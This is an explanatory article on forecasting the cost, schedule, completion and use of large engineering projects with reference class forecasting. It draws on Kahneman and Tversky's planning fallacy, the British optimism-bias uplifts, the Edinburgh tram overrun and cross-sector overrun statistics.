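# Forecasting whether large and novel engineering projects will succeed: the outside view and base rates

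## Two ways to predict a project, and what success means

Before anyone will pay for a large engineering project such as a railway, tunnel or power station, planners have to estimate what it will cost, when it will open and how many people will use it. They usually work this out from the project's own design and schedule. The outside view instead predicts the outcome from the record of similar projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea in the 1970s. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg describes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) how the British government decided in 2004 to use a formal version, called reference class forecasting, when appraising large transport projects.

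### The curriculum project

The standard illustration is a textbook project rather than an engineering one. In the mid-1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. It included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum specialist who headed the Hebrew University's School of Education. Within about a year the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes asking each member to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months.

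Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated this team slightly below average. Fox had known all this from the start, but his own written guess had fallen within the range of the team's guesses.

In an earlier version of the story, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints, Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo wrote that the forecast was "quietly dropped from active debate". The team worked on the textbook for another eight years. By then the Ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and it never used the book.

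The team's first guess was an inside view, a forecast based on the project's own plan, its parts and the events the team expected. They knew how many chapters they had to write and how long two of them had taken. Fox's answer was an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past projects turned out. Those projects are the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or to what extent, an outcome occurred among them. Here the base rate of abandonment was 40%. A forecaster who knows only a project's class should predict the typical outcome for that class, then adjust the prediction when evidence about the particular project comes in. Kahneman compares this to guessing a woman's height by starting from the average for her city, then guessing higher after learning that her son plays center for his school basketball team.

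The story is weak evidence because Fox was recalling cases from memory and nobody checked them. Kahneman himself calls the forecast's accuracy in this case a fluke. He argues more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the plan's own estimate is far off.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky first set out those general grounds in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the American military's research agency. They distinguished two types of information a forecaster may have. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as the sales of novels in general. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional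 information. They thought this was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

Planning was one of Kahneman and Tversky's main examples. Scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even after missing many of their own deadlines, and Kahneman and Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but they noted that people also make the error when they are penalized for underestimating, which suggests a flaw in how they forecast.

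Their explanation is partly arithmetic. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses them all. Suppose a project could face ten independent disturbances, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one delay. Adding a few months for slippage rarely solves the problem, because the adjusted date stays too close to the original one, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

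Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long such projects usually take instead of listing the ways in which a plan might fail. They wrote that this distributional information gives some protection against wholly unrealistic forecasts but does not guarantee accurate ones, and that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically.

Later experiments support the diagnosis. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study in which the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students for realistic estimates of when they would finish their honors theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% finished late. The researchers asked towards the end of the academic year, when most of the uncertainty should already have gone.

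In 2003 Lovallo and Kahneman presented the argument to business executives. According to Flyvbjerg, they attributed the planning fallacy to the inside view and recommended the outside view to correct it. Part of their evidence for this remedy was an experiment with new college students. Students in one group rated their own academic prospects and expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers, which cannot be true of a whole class. Students in a second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average rating was 20% lower. The questions reduced the students' overconfidence but did not eliminate it, and rating oneself against classmates is a very different task from estimating the cost of a tunnel.

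Flyvbjerg (2003) raised a different objection in *Delusions of Success*, a short reply to the two men. He praised their treatment of overoptimism and the outside view but thought they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. Researchers now separate optimism bias, an unintended tendency to expect better results than experience supports, from strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understatement of costs or overstatement of benefits to win approval. A record of past outcomes reflects both, so it is useful for prediction even when nobody can tell which was at work.

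### Four questions in one

Asking whether a project will succeed combines four questions: whether it will be finished, what it will cost, when it will open, and whether people will use it as much as forecast. A project can succeed on some of these and fail on others. The curriculum team finished its project, but late, and people used the result less than forecast.

The table below illustrates this with an invented tram line. The second column gives the figures on which a city council approved the line, and the third gives what happened.

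| Question | At approval | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it finished? | Line to open | Line opened | Yes |
| At what cost? | Base estimate £400 million; budget £520 million | £500 million, in the same prices | 25% over the estimate, within the budget |
| When? | 4 years | 6 years | 50% late |
| Is it used? | 20 million trips a year | 12 million trips a year | 40% short |

The council's treasurer could call this tram a success and its transport planner could call it a failure, and both would be right.

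Real projects can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. The Channel Tunnel was completed, but at about double the forecast cost after adjusting for inflation. Revenue fell far below projections, and the owner, Eurotunnel, stopped paying interest on its loans in 1995 and did not recover until 2007, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. The German truck-tolling system Toll Collect was due to start in January 2003 but started in 2005. It eventually worked, but the government lost €156 million a month in tolls during the delay.

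Each question needs its own record, and some records are larger than others. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects compiled, draws on 355 rail projects for cost but only 133 for delay and 132 for passenger numbers. None of these figures can be used to estimate whether a project will be finished. An overrun is calculated by comparing an estimate with the actual cost at completion, so abandoned projects are left out. A forecaster also needs a completion rate, the share of proposed or started projects that are finished and enter service. Fox supplied one from memory, and it changes the forecast a good deal. His figure of seven to ten years covered only the teams that finished, and about 40% never did. The team therefore had about a 60% chance of producing any textbook within ten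 years and, judging by the cases Fox could recall, no chance of producing one within 30 months.

### How to read the numbers

The tram's base estimate of £400 million is its expected cost before any allowance for risk or optimism. Overrun is the actual figure divided by the estimate, minus one:

overrun = (actual ÷ estimated) − 1

The same formula applies to time, measured from approval to opening, and to use, where a negative result is a benefit shortfall. The British study measures use as the number of passengers for rail and vehicles for roads, normally in the first year of operation.

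Forecasters have to compare costs in constant prices, which means removing general inflation first. If the tram's bills came to £600 million in the money of the day, and prices rose by 20% between the estimate and the spending, the cost in the estimate's prices is 600 ÷ 1.2, or £500 million. That is 25% over the £400 million estimate. Without the correction, the overrun would appear to be 50%, half of it due to inflation.

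The result also depends on which estimate goes into the formula. The UK government's *Cost estimating guidance* treats an estimate as a range that should narrow as the project develops, so using a late estimate will usually make the project look better. Most researchers use the estimate at the formal decision to build, defined in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) as the final business case or final investment decision. The managers of two Scandinavian crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, objected. They wanted to use a later budget that the project companies had drawn up after politicians approved design changes. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) defends the earlier date because an overrun should test whether the people who approved the project had sound information at the time. Even the formal date can be too late. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale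 Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes cases in which the parties had committed themselves before the official vote, usually on a lower estimate, so the official overrun is too small.

The tram's budget of £520 million is a different kind of number from its estimate. Project planners often state a budget together with the chance of staying within it. A project has a 50% chance of staying within its P50 budget and an 80% chance of staying within its P80 budget. The uplift is the percentage added to the base estimate to reach such a budget. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), guidance for appraising British transport schemes, includes an example with a base cost of £280,000. The scheme has only a 12% chance of costing that much or less. Its P50 is £312,000, an uplift of about 11%, and its P80 is £348,000, an uplift of about 24%. The average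 of all the possible outcomes is £320,000, which is higher than the P50 because costs can rise much further above the P50 than they can fall below it.

Projects still exceed a P80 budget one time in five, and the P80 figure alone does not show by how much. The percentages can come from a list of the project's own risks, as in the department's example, or from the spread of past overruns, as in reference class forecasting.

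### The difficulty with new things

All of this assumes that comparable projects exist. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977 that some problems are essentially unique because little or no relevant distributional information is available. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia. In such cases the expert has only singular information, which people already trust too much.

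They also suggested a partial solution, which is to compare projects by the percentage by which each exceeded its budget. Forecasters can do this even for development projects in different technologies, whose dollar figures may have nothing in common. The percentage depends on how realistic the planners were, and planners in different fields tend to make similar mistakes. Using percentages also discourages people from treating their own project as unique, a belief that grows with close involvement whether or not it is true.

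In 2006, Flyvbjerg conceded that choosing a reference class is harder when precedents are scarce, as with new and unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecast from precedent may miss an outcome more extreme than any on record. But he argued that most projects use well-known technology and are new only to the organization or place that undertakes them. His paper was about a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, and plenty of other cities had already built trams. He expected bias to be worst, and the outside view to help most, in such projects, where the people in charge have never done one before.

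That answer works well for a city building its first tram, but much less well for the inventor of a new kind of vehicle or the official deciding whether to fund one. The Department for Transport advises that particularly novel schemes may need more than the standard uplift, and that a project outside its usual categories may need its own reference class, which assumes that someone can find similar projects to include. Cost, time and use can be compared across technologies as percentages of their forecasts, but completion has no forecast figure to divide by. To estimate the chance that a new kind of railway will ever carry passengers, a forecaster must first decide which earlier proposals were of the same kind, then count those that came to nothing.

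## From past outcomes to a budget

When a new project has close precedents, a forecaster can turn their record into a budget in three steps: choose a reference class of similar past projects, work out how far each one overran, and place the new project within that spread. The forecaster does not have to predict particular strikes, floods or design changes, because the record already includes their usual effect.

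### The three steps

Flyvbjerg advises making the class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its members are comparable with the new project. These aims conflict, since every restriction that makes the projects more alike leaves fewer of them. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) suggest starting with at least 20 to 30 projects and using statistical tests to decide which types belong together. They found light rail statistically similar to other rail, so a tram promoter who left out other rail projects would discard useful evidence.

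The second step is to calculate each project's overrun, in constant prices and from the same stage of approval, and put the results in order. Suppose that ten past tram lines overran by these amounts (ten is too few in practice, but it keeps the arithmetic short):

−5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 35%, 50%, 60%, 120%

The third step is to decide how much risk of overspending to accept and read off the matching overrun:

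budget = base estimate × (1 + u)

Here r is the accepted risk, and the uplift u is the overrun that a share 1 − r of past projects did not exceed. The invented tram line has a base estimate of £400 million. If the council accepts a 50% risk, u is 20%, because five of the ten lines overran by 20% or less, and the P50 budget is £480 million. If it accepts only a 20% risk, u is 50% and the P80 budget is £600 million. The council's actual budget of £520 million was 30% above the base estimate. Six of the ten lines overran by 30% or less, so this was a P60 budget.

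The worst overrun on the list affects neither the P50 nor the P80. If it had been 400% instead of 120%, both budgets would be unchanged, but a council whose project overran by that much would be ruined.

A forecaster may also ask whether the new project is safer or riskier than others in its class. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller uplift only if managers have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did, and he would want a larger one if the evidence shows that they estimate worse. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that this adjustment can bring optimism back unless the evidence is objective.

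### The British uplifts of 2004

In 2003 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, told government departments that project appraisers were systematically too optimistic and should correct their estimates using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out the corrections for transport, and published them in August 2004. The rail class included metros, trams, conventional railways, high-speed lines and guided buses that ran on tracks. Guided buses that ran on wheels were classed with roads.

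| Type of project | Past projects | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

Half of the rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, so a promoter who added nothing to the base estimate was budgeting for an unusually good result. Bridges and tunnels typically overran by less, but their overruns varied more. Moving from a P50 to a P80 budget adds £32 million for a tunnel with a base estimate of £100 million, and £17 million for a railway with the same estimate. A P90 budget requires an uplift of 45% for roads and 68% for rail.

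The upper figures are based on few cases. Of the 46 rail projects, only about nine lie above the P80 and about five above the P90. Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the 2004 rail figures with a larger, newer set and found that its P80 was higher and its P40 lower. The department has since adopted uplifts from the 2020 study, which drew on far more rail projects.

A planner applies an uplift by adding that percentage to the base estimate. A motorway with a base estimate of £100 million needs a budget of £115 million at P50 and £132 million at P80. A £300 million metro needs £420 million at P50 and, with the 57% uplift, £471 million at P80. Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper gives £504 million for the metro's P80, but that figure uses the P90 uplift of 68%.

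Flyvbjerg recommends the P50 for investors who fund many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. The owner of a single project has no such savings. For projects with no access to extra money, Flyvbjerg suggests the P80 or even the P90. The Department for Transport was typically willing to accept a 20% risk of overrun on large local schemes.

The advice to large funders works only if the savings on some projects are about as big as the overruns on others, and often they are not. Suppose a government pays for ten £400 million trams, gives each a P50 budget of £480 million, and the overruns match the list above. Four lines come in under budget by a total of £280 million. Five go over by a total of £780 million, more than half of it from one line, which leaves the government £500 million short. To cover all ten, it would have needed to budget the average cost of £530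 million a line, £50 million above the P50. P80 budgets would have set aside £700 million more than the ten lines needed.

### Pulling a guess toward the average

A flat uplift treats every estimate in a class alike. The most careful estimate for a railway and the most careless both go up by 57%. Kahneman and Tversky's own correction was different. It starts from a forecaster's intuitive estimate of the outcome and moves it toward the class average, by an amount that depends on how predictable such outcomes are:

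corrected = mean + ρ × (intuitive − mean)

The mean is the average outcome in the class. ρ (rho) is the correlation between estimates and outcomes. It is 1 when the estimates track the outcomes perfectly, and 0 when they are no help in predicting which projects will do better than others.

Suppose that past tram lines took an average of seven years from approval to opening, and that a city's planners expect theirs to take four. If ρ is 0.4, the corrected forecast is 7 + 0.4 × (4 − 7), or 5.8 years. It would be seven years if ρ were 0 and four if ρ were 1. If planners in a second city expect nine years, the same correction gives 7.8, which shortens their forecast and brings the two cities' forecasts closer together. If past lines had typically run 50% late, a flat uplift would instead turn four years into six and nine into 13.5, lengthening both forecasts and widening the gap between them.

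The two methods correct different errors. If every city's estimate is exactly three years too short, the estimates correlate perfectly with the outcomes, so ρ is 1 and Kahneman and Tversky's formula leaves every estimate three years short. An uplift would remove most of that shared error, but it cannot help when estimates are right on average yet a poor guide to which projects will be slow. A forecaster who suspects both errors can apply the uplift first and then the formula. For the first city, the uplift gives six years, and the formula then gives 7 + 0.4 × (6 − 7), or 6.6 years.

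The methods also need different data. An uplift requires only past percentage errors, which are comparable between a short tram line and a long one. The correction requires an estimate of ρ and outcomes that are themselves comparable, in years or in cost per kilometre. Bayesian updating is also based on this idea of giving the evidence about a particular case more or less weight.

Official and academic accounts of reference class forecasting describe it in Kahneman and Tversky's terms, so the two are easy to confuse. The National Infrastructure Commission (2020), which advises the British government, explains that the method moves the best guess toward the most likely result for the class and widens the range of possible results to match the class's range. Flyvbjerg describes it similarly. The part about widening the range fits the British uplifts well, since they come from the whole spread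 of past results, but the part about moving the best guess fits only loosely because the calculation doesn't use ρ.

### Edinburgh's trams

The 2004 uplifts were first used in practice in October of that year, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. Transport Initiatives Edinburgh, a company that the city council had set up to deliver transport projects, wanted to build the line. Its base estimate was £255 million, to which it had added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million.

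Arup thought the company had prepared the estimate rigorously, using a database of costs and comparisons with other British light rail schemes. Arup then applied the rail uplifts to the base estimate. The P50 came to £357 million and the P80 to £400 million, so judging by past railways, the line would probably cost more than £320 million. Arup added that even these figures were likely to be low, because the uplifts came from projects at the decision to build and Line 2 was at an earlier stage, when estimates tend to be less reliable. The rules allowed a smaller uplift if a promoter could show strong evidence of better risk control, but Arup found the case for one weak.

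Nobody can check that forecast against a final bill, because the scheme that went ahead had a different scope. In December 2007 the company's final business case put the cost of Phase 1a, a line from the airport to Newhaven, at £498 million. The Scottish Government and the council had committed £545 million. The estimate included a risk allowance of 15% of construction costs. The company regarded this as enough for a P90 budget, but the 2004 figure for a railway at P90 was 68%.

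Flyvbjerg and Budzier, whom the later public inquiry engaged as experts, traced how the allowance became so small. Flyvbjerg was not neutral, because he had helped devise the uplifts that the company set aside, but the documents support most of the account. In 2005 the planners argued that a tram was "standard" civil engineering, which gave them a starting uplift of 44%. The study they relied on, a 2002 review by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, would have given 66% for non-standard work, and its data for the standard class came from three road schemes. The planners then cut the 44% to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks. By 2006 they had dropped the uplift and relied on a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer simulation that randomly combines a project's listed risks many thousands of times. Its inputs were the judgments of the project's own experts, so the forecast was again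 an inside view.

The company defended this by saying that its P90 allowance was larger than the official method would produce. At that late stage, the official method was to take the average result of the risk analysis and add 6%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the two for Phase 1a and a planned branch together and found that the claim was wrong. The company's allowance was £51.6 million, while the official method gave £72.6 million. But using the official method would have raised the total only from £580 million to about £601 million. They concluded that the 6% was itself too low and that the data did not support it.

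The line opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and went only as far as York Place in the city centre. Its reported cost was £776.7 million, £231.7 million more than the budget for the whole route to Newhaven. The inquiry found that this figure was too low and gave a best estimate of £835.7 million, according to The Edinburgh Reporter (2023). The council had charged some tram costs to other budgets and left out the cost of borrowing £231 million, and a landowner had a substantial claim that nobody had known about. The Herald reported that the council later spent another £207.3 million to reach Newhaven. That section opened in 2023.

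The 2004 uplifts would have given a much better warning than the company's own analysis did. The final business case had a base estimate of about £449 million. Adding 40% gives £629 million, 57% gives £705 million and 68% gives £754 million. The reported cost of the shortened line was higher than all three. The comparison is rough, because inflation raised the final cost and leaving out the stretch to Newhaven lowered it. One project also can't show whether the uplifts were right, because even if they were, one railway in ten should exceed its P90.

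Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% in real terms, which would be ordinary for a railway, between the 2004 P50 and P80. However, this figure may not be adjusted for inflation, because dividing the reported cost of £776.7 million by the 2008 budget of £512 million, with no adjustment, also gives 52%. That budget included £31 million for risk. The same cost is 73% above the 2007 base estimate, which had no risk allowance.

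### Counting the same risk twice

The choice of baseline, which can change an overrun from 73% to 52%, can cause as large an error when a planner applies an uplift. An uplift works only on the kind of estimate that researchers used to measure it. For a Department for Transport note on rail costs, researchers removed the contingency allowance from estimates before comparing them with final costs, so a planner using these uplifts has to remove the contingency from the new estimate too.

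Suppose a railway has a base estimate of £100 million and its engineers have added £15 million for contingency. With an uplift of 40%, the budget should be £140 million. A planner who applies the 40% to £115 million gets £161 million and counts many of the same risks twice. But if the researchers had measured overruns from estimates that already included contingency, applying the uplift to £100 million would give too small a budget. In 2004, Arup avoided double counting by applying the uplift to Line 2's base estimate of £255 million. Using the promoter's £320 million would have given a P80 of about £502 million instead of £400 million.

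The Department for Transport's 2024 guidance treats a project's own risk analysis and the uplift as alternatives when promoters report a scheme's cost. Under the guidance, promoters should do both exercises, because a list of known risks leaves out the unforeseen ones, but they should apply the uplift to the base cost alone.

HM Treasury instead subtracts the cost of prevented risks from the optimism allowance. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an unusual civil engineering project with a base estimate of £100 million and an optimism allowance of 66%, for a total of £166 million. The planners then find a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million on a measure that fully prevents it. The measure raises the base estimate to £110 million, but the allowance falls from £66 million to £36 million because it no longer has to cover that risk. The new total is £146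 million.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on planners knowing they have prevented the risk. Edinburgh's planners thought their contracts would pass the main risks to private firms and bring optimism bias close to zero by the time they signed. But Mott MacDonald's review had attributed only 2% of the cost optimism in comparable projects to procurement. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that the council could not test such a strategy until construction began, and they would treat any first-time arrangement as an added risk.

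### Who holds the reserve

A correct budget may still do harm if managers regard all of it as theirs to spend. Most projects with a P80 budget will have money left over if managers control costs as tightly as before, but they may be less careful with a larger budget. Flyvbjerg cites a saying in construction that reserves get spent simply because they are there. If that happened regularly, the uplifts would look more accurate than they were, because the larger budgets would have helped cause the higher costs.

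He recommends combining uplifts with tight contracts, and giving promoters continued incentives to assess risks well and control costs. As another remedy, the Department for Transport suggests that a project might hold enough contingency to cover its average expected cost, while the body responsible for the whole portfolio holds the reserve up to the P80. In the guidance's £280,000 example, the project would have £320,000 and the portfolio body would hold another £28,000. But if money is hard to get from the portfolio body later, managers have a reason to ask for too much at the start. A 2013 study by the Infrastructure Risk Group, which the department summarises, found that difficult procedures for releasing funds encouraged excessive contingencies.

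### What British rules now require

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) is its central guidance on public spending proposals, and government departments must follow it when a proposal involves significant public money. It requires appraisers to adjust explicitly for optimism bias from the outset by raising estimates of cost and time and lowering estimates of benefits. Appraisers should base the size of each adjustment on the average error in the organisation's own past forecasts, with similar proposals elsewhere as further evidence. As the project develops, they should reduce the adjustment in proportion to the risks they have prevented.

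Adjusting an estimate by the average error gives an expected cost, but it doesn't let the forecaster choose how likely the budget is to be enough. The average overrun for the ten invented trams is 32.5%, and six of the ten had overruns no larger than that. The Green Book explains how to find a P90 for a road by ranking comparable roads by cost and taking the one at the 90th percentile. This reference class uses actual costs instead of percentage overruns, so the roads have to be of similar size. The Treasury cautions that a P90 often misses rare and extremely expensive outcomes.

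Organisations without records of their own may use the generic figures in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias. These figures are still in use, but the evidence behind them is limited. The 66% in the 2026 worked example matches the figure for non-standard civil engineering in Mott MacDonald's 2002 review, which included 13 such projects. Transport planners have better data. The Department for Transport's 2024 guidance, which it has since replaced, set the rail uplift at 56% for an early outline of a scheme, 33% at the next stage and 30% for the full business case. For roads the figures were 46%, 23% and 20%. The department also publishes the full curves in its *TAG* optimism bias workbook, so promoters can test other levels of risk.

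The Treasury and the department have differed on whether an uplift should affect the budget. Under the 2026 Green Book, whatever remains of the optimism adjustment becomes part of the contingency, along with any identified risks that the planners have not prevented. The organisation uses this sum to judge what reserves it may need, but typically does not give it to the project, because the government insures itself. The department's 2024 guidance confined uplifts to the economic case, the part of an application that weighs a scheme's benefits against its costs. Its preferred basis for contingency in the financial case was the project's own risk analysis. A promoter following that guidance would have used the outside view to test whether a railway was worth building, but the inside view to decide how much money to set aside.

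## What past projects show

Most large projects on record cost more than their base estimates and opened later than planned, and most railways carried fewer passengers than forecast. The size of these errors depends heavily on the type of project. On average, solar farms finish close to budget, while nuclear power stations cost more than twice their estimates.

### Results by type of project

In the table below, the figures for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings come from the UK government's 2020 study. For dams, *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) gathered cost records on 245 projects in 65 countries, and *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared forecast and actual benefits. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) covered 23 Summer and Winter Games. The newest averages for power stations are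 from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026). All costs are in constant prices. The baseline is the decision to build, except for the Olympics, where it is the host city's bid.

| Type of project | Measure | Projects | Mean | Median | P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Cost | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Rail | Time | 133 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Rail | Use | 132 | −25% | −30% | −64% |
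| Roads | Cost | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Roads | Time | 340 | 20% | 11% | 57% |
| Roads | Use | 973 | −5% | −7% | −35% |
| Bridges and tunnels | Cost | 117 | 28% | 20% | 62% |
| Bridges and tunnels | Time | 54 | 17% | 4% | 40% |
| Bridges and tunnels | Use | 53 | −13% | −14% | −47% |
| Buildings | Cost | 149 | 44% | 13% | 84% |
| Buildings | Time | 112 | 32% | 5% | 68% |
| Buildings | Use | 21 | −4% | −4% | −48% |
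| Large dams | Cost | 245 | 96% | 27% | 99% |
| Large dams | Time | 239 | 44% | 27% | 66% |
| Large dams | Benefits | 84 | −11% | – | – |
| Olympic Games | Cost | 23 | 159% | 118% | 273% |
| Nuclear power | Cost | 196 | 120% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Wind power | Cost | 84 | 12% | 0–50% | under 50% |
| Solar power | Cost | 41 | 1% | 0% or less | under 50% |

A P80 of −64% for use means that on four railways in five, use was no more than 64% below forecast. The sample size for road use is uncertain because the British study gives it as both 973 and 793. The medians and P80s for power stations are limits worked out from other published figures. For example, 55% of nuclear projects overran by more than 50%, so the median overrun must be above 50%.

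The invented tram line cost 25% more than estimated, finished 50% late and carried 40% fewer passengers than forecast. Each result was worse than the rail median but within the P80, so the line was a fairly ordinary project by the standards of past railways.

Planners have predicted road traffic much better than railway passenger numbers. The median road carried 7% less traffic than forecast, while the median railway fell 30% short. A shortfall in use also makes a cost overrun more damaging. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, railways cost 40% more than estimated on average and carried 34% fewer passengers. A railway expected to return £2 of benefits for every £1 spent would return only about 94p (2 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40) if both averages applied, so it would no longer cover its cost.

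Sometimes higher use makes up for the extra cost. Denmark's Great Belt road bridge overran by 45%, but its benefits were 90% above forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that in 80% of projects the benefits did not compensate for the overrun.

Their benefit figures mostly cover the first year of operation, which may understate the benefits of a railway that needs time to attract passengers. They reply that projects with a poor first year tend to keep falling short. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, its trains carried only 45% of the passengers forecast for the opening year. Few projects have records long enough to test this more widely.

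Flyvbjerg or Budzier worked on every study in the table, and Budzier runs Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy behind the British figures, so agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be. Other researchers dispute some of the group's methods. The figures cover only finished projects, except for the 2024 Paris Olympics, whose cost was still an estimate.

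In 2025 Benjamin Sovacool, Hanee Ryu and colleagues at Boston University published a study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries. The projects cost on average 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer than planned, according to the university's summary by Hurley. *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (pv magazine, 2025) gives the averages for each technology. Nuclear plants cost 102.5% more than estimated, hydroelectric projects 36.7% more and wind farms 5.2% more, while solar plants cost 2.2% less. Nuclear projects were 35 months late on average and hydroelectric ones 27 months late. Solar projects were typically early or only slightly late.

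Both research groups rank the four technologies in the same order, with nuclear the worst and solar the best. Solar and wind farms may do better because they repeat small standard units. The groups disagree about the average overrun for dams. The Boston figure is 36.7%, less than half the 75% that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for 300 hydroelectric dams in 2026. A few extremely expensive dams can change an average a great deal, so they could explain a gap like this even if typical dams in the two samples were similar.

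### How many projects meet every target

Flyvbjerg's best-known figures show how few projects meet several targets at once. His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that of more than 16,000 projects, a little under half were on budget, and about 8.5% were on budget and on time. Budzier gives similar figures for more than 22,000 projects in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). Half were on budget, 8% were on budget and on time, and only 0.5% met their targets for cost, time and benefits.

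The database covers projects from more than 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* But few of them are likely to have complete records. The 2026 paper describes a database of over 16,000 projects, of which 11,011 had comparable cost figures. Data on benefits are harder to find. Flyvbjerg and Bester had both cost and benefit data for only 327 of their 2,062 projects. The 0.5% is probably based on a small part of the 22,000 projects, but the Institute's account does not give the number used.

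The overall share of projects on budget also depends on the mix of projects. Budzier and Flyvbjerg listed the share for 25 types of project. Weighting each type by its number of projects gives 48% on budget, close to Gardner's figure. But 46% of the projects are in information technology (IT), where 59% were on budget. Without IT projects, the overall share falls to 39%. The share is 29% for rail, 3% for nuclear power and zero for the Olympics.

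The 0.5% also looks low compared with the results of the British study. In that study, about three in ten railways were within their cost estimates, four in ten were on time and three in ten met their passenger forecasts. If these results were independent, 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 3.6%, would meet all three targets. Projects that keep to their budgets are probably more likely to open on time, which would raise the share further. The British fractions are rounded and come from different sets of projects, so the comparison does not prove the 0.5% wrong. Still, treating 0.5% as the base rate for a new railway would be a mistake.

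It is also a strict test, because a bridge that opens a week late and 1% over budget fails it, as did the 1976 Montreal Olympics, which went 720% over budget. A forecaster usually needs to know both whether a project will miss a target and how far it is likely to miss each one.

### Fat tails

Building projects have a median cost overrun of 13% but a mean of 44%, because the one in five that overran by more than 84% pull up the average. When extreme results are common enough to dominate the average, the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail.

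One extreme project can raise the mean overrun much more than the median. Across 23 Olympic Games, the mean was 159% and the median was 118%. Without Montreal, the mean falls to 134% and the median to about 117%.

The gap for buildings would be even wider if the British figures included every project. Oxford Global Projects left out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results when it calculated its means. It recommended these trimmed means for economic appraisal because a few extreme overruns would otherwise lead to very large uplifts.

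IT projects give a rough idea of how much trimming lowers the mean. The British study has a trimmed mean of 42% for 5,303 IT projects, while the 2026 paper has an untrimmed mean of 73% for 5,360. Some of the difference may come from changes in the data, but the two samples are nearly the same size. For a government funding many IT projects, the trimmed mean could be much too low, because the government also has to pay for the worst 5%.

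Extreme errors are less common in forecasts of a project's use than in forecasts of its cost. A railway's passenger numbers cannot fall more than 100% below forecast, but its cost has no upper limit. Flyvbjerg and Bester measured kurtosis, a statistic that rises when extreme results become more common. They found a kurtosis of 6.5 for benefits and 724 for costs, compared with 3 for a normal bell curve.

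Flyvbjerg and colleagues went further in 2026 by fitting a curve called a Pareto distribution to the projects that exceeded their estimates. Its formula is:

share of projects above x = (m ÷ x)^α

Here x is actual cost divided by estimated cost, m is the point at which the tail begins, and the share is calculated only among projects above m. A smaller α means a fatter tail. The estimates of α are 2.63 for solar, wind, pipelines and electricity transmission combined, and 0.97 for all other project types.

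Suppose 100 projects each cost more than 1.5 times their estimates. With an α of 2.63, about 16 of them would cost more than three times their estimates and three would cost more than six times. With an α of 0.97, those numbers rise to 51 and 26.

When α is 1 or less, the curve has no finite mean. Each project still has a finite cost, but the average of past projects never settles, because sooner or later a new project is expensive enough to push it up again. Flyvbjerg calls this "regression to the tail". Such a curve still has a P80, but it has no stable average on which to base a budget.

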